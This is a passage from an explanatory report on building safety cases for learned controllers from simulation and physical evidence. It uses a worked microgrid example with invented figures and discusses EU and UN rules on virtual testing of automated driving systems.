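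Project Bluebird plans a live shadow trial, in which agents would follow real traffic without controlling it. The trial can show whether the agents' decisions look sensible under real traffic conditions, but not how real aircraft would respond to those decisions.

### A worked argument for a learned microgrid controller

Suppose the village buys a large battery so that it can run as a microgrid when the main line fails. A controller trained by reinforcement learning sends new settings to the battery and solar inverters every second. The engineers want to claim that the voltage at all five meters stays between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit in normal operation and returns to that range within one second of a fault. The figures in this example are invented.

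In simulation, the finished controller keeps the voltage between 0.965 and 1.035, a margin of 0.015. If the measured voltage is always within 0.01 of the simulated one, and the meters are accurate to 0.002, the real voltage can differ from the simulated one by at most 0.012. That leaves a real margin of at least 0.003. The case needs seven supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Can simulation alone supply it? |
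|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated and measured voltages differ by at most 0.01 in a defined operating range | Measurements from the village across that range | A larger difference, or a part of the range without measurements | No |
| The simulated margin is at least 0.015 | Simulated runs of the finished controller, with a search for the worst case | One run with a smaller margin | Yes |
| Nobody tuned the model on the validation data | A model version fixed before the data existed | Any adjustment after the comparison | No |
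| The inverters ride through faults, and the voltage recovers within a second | Tests of real inverters on a bench, and recordings of natural faults | A trip that the model did not predict, or an untested type of fault | No |
| The model has the same settings as the installed equipment | Settings and software versions read from the inverters | A mismatch, or a protective function missing from the model | No |
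| A monitor detects trouble, and a fallback acts in time | Tests on the installed equipment | A slow fallback, or a faulty meter that misleads both monitor and controller | Only for the program's logic |
| The engineers stop relying on the case when its conditions no longer hold | A list of those conditions, with automatic checks | A change that nobody records | No |

#### Getting the validation data

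The first claim is the hardest to support. Measurements made under the old controller cover only the voltages it produced, and the learned controller will produce others. The engineers therefore need data from the learned controller before they have shown that it is safe. They could start with a trial in which the learned controller acts only while the voltage is between 0.97 and 1.03, and a conventional controller takes over outside that band. They could widen the band as measurements accumulate.

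If they use these measurements to tune the model or retrain the controller, they need new ones for validation.

Even if sixty days passed without a difference above 0.01, larger differences could still occur on about 5% of days. To claim that the voltage *always* stays within its limits, the engineers would need a limit on the error at each step and a bound on how those errors accumulate. Otherwise they should state the top claim as a rate, because it can't be stronger than the evidence supporting it.

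#### Finding the smallest simulated margin

Simulation is most useful for the second claim. The engineers can simulate thousands of days and search for combinations of sunshine and demand that push the voltage towards its limits. They have to do this with the finished controller, since training only kept an average cost below a threshold. They should also repeat the worst runs with a shorter time step to check for numerical errors. Training with an upper limit of 1.035 instead of 1.05 would make the controller more likely to leave the necessary margin.

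#### Faults and settings

A limit of 0.01 on the voltage error makes little sense during a short circuit, when the voltage may fall by half within milliseconds. For faults, the engineers should check whether the same inverters stay connected in the simulation and on the bench, and compare the recovery times. Suppose the simulated voltage recovers in 0.6 seconds, and the simulator has been up to 0.3 seconds too fast in bench tests. If later faults resemble those on the bench, the real voltage should recover within 0.9 seconds, which still meets the requirement.

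Simulations can help select faults for bench tests by showing which come closest to the limit. The tests should also include some faults that the simulated inverters handle easily, because a protective function missing from the simulation would make a dangerous fault look easy.

Comparing settings is the cheapest check in the table and requires no simulation. It would catch the kind of mismatch that NERC found at most of the plants in its survey. It wouldn't show that the inverters behave as configured, so it can't replace the bench tests.

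#### Monitoring and the end of the case

The monitor should check both that the village is still in the defined operating range and how far the measured voltage is from the prediction. If either check fails, a simpler controller takes over. Varlamis and colleagues call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. The simpler controller needs its own safety argument, and its response time has to be measured on the installed equipment, including the communication link.

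Some events should invalidate the safety case even if the monitor raises no alarm, including an inverter software update, retraining of the controller, a large increase in solar panels, and a fault in which the inverters behave differently from the model. The village would then go back to the conventional controller until the engineers had renewed the affected evidence.

To decide how large a change has to be, they can use sensitivity analysis. Barbedienne and colleagues describe the Morris method, which starts from several random sets of parameter values and changes one parameter at a time. With p parameters and r starting points, it takes

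r(p + 1)

simulation runs, or 210 for 20 parameters and 10 starting points. If the peak voltage depends strongly on the battery's response time and hardly at all on the length of a certain cable, the engineers should watch the response time. The method can't warn them about a parameter that the model doesn't contain.

### How much of the case simulation can carry

The EU regulation describes a simulation accurate enough to serve as a "virtual proving ground". The main attraction is that a manufacturer can simulate millions of situations, including collisions too dangerous to stage. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance under which authorities could also run their confirmatory tests virtually, within the simulation's stated scope (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If an authority used the manufacturer's simulation, its tests would repeat any errors in that simulation.

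A stricter policy is to use simulation only to choose physical tests, and to count only the physical results as evidence. Fremont and colleagues used more than a thousand simulated cases to help choose their seven track cases. The safety case then doesn't need a bound on the simulator's error. But simulation can only reveal dangers that the simulator represents, and physical tests are usually too few to establish a low failure rate.

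It is better to decide separately for each property how much to rely on simulation. The village's ordinary noon voltage changes slowly, and the engineers can measure it on hundreds of days. They then need the simulator mostly for conditions between those they have measured, so it can supply most of the runs. Measurements of the response to a severe fault are rare, and the inverters' software can abruptly change how they behave, so the engineers should use simulation mainly to choose bench tests.

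The amount of physical evidence needed also depends on the simulated margin. If the margin is 0.05 and the estimated error is 0.01, the claim holds even if the engineers have underestimated the error by a factor of four. With a margin of 0.012, the claim fails if they have underestimated the error by more than 20%, and they would need much more physical evidence to rule that out.

The UN rules leave this division to the manufacturer and the assessor. According to the forum's records on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules relied more on the safety case and on monitoring in use than on fixed pass/fail tests. That flexibility suits systems as different as a parking system and a motorway truck, but it makes the result depend on how hard the assessor looks for defeaters.

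Assessors could make the search harder to evade by choosing some physical tests at random from the whole operating range, without consulting the simulator. The manufacturer would have to record the simulator's prediction before each test. If the system then failed a test that the simulator had predicted it would pass comfortably, that failure would count as evidence against the simulator's other passes until engineers had found the cause and shown which passes it affected.
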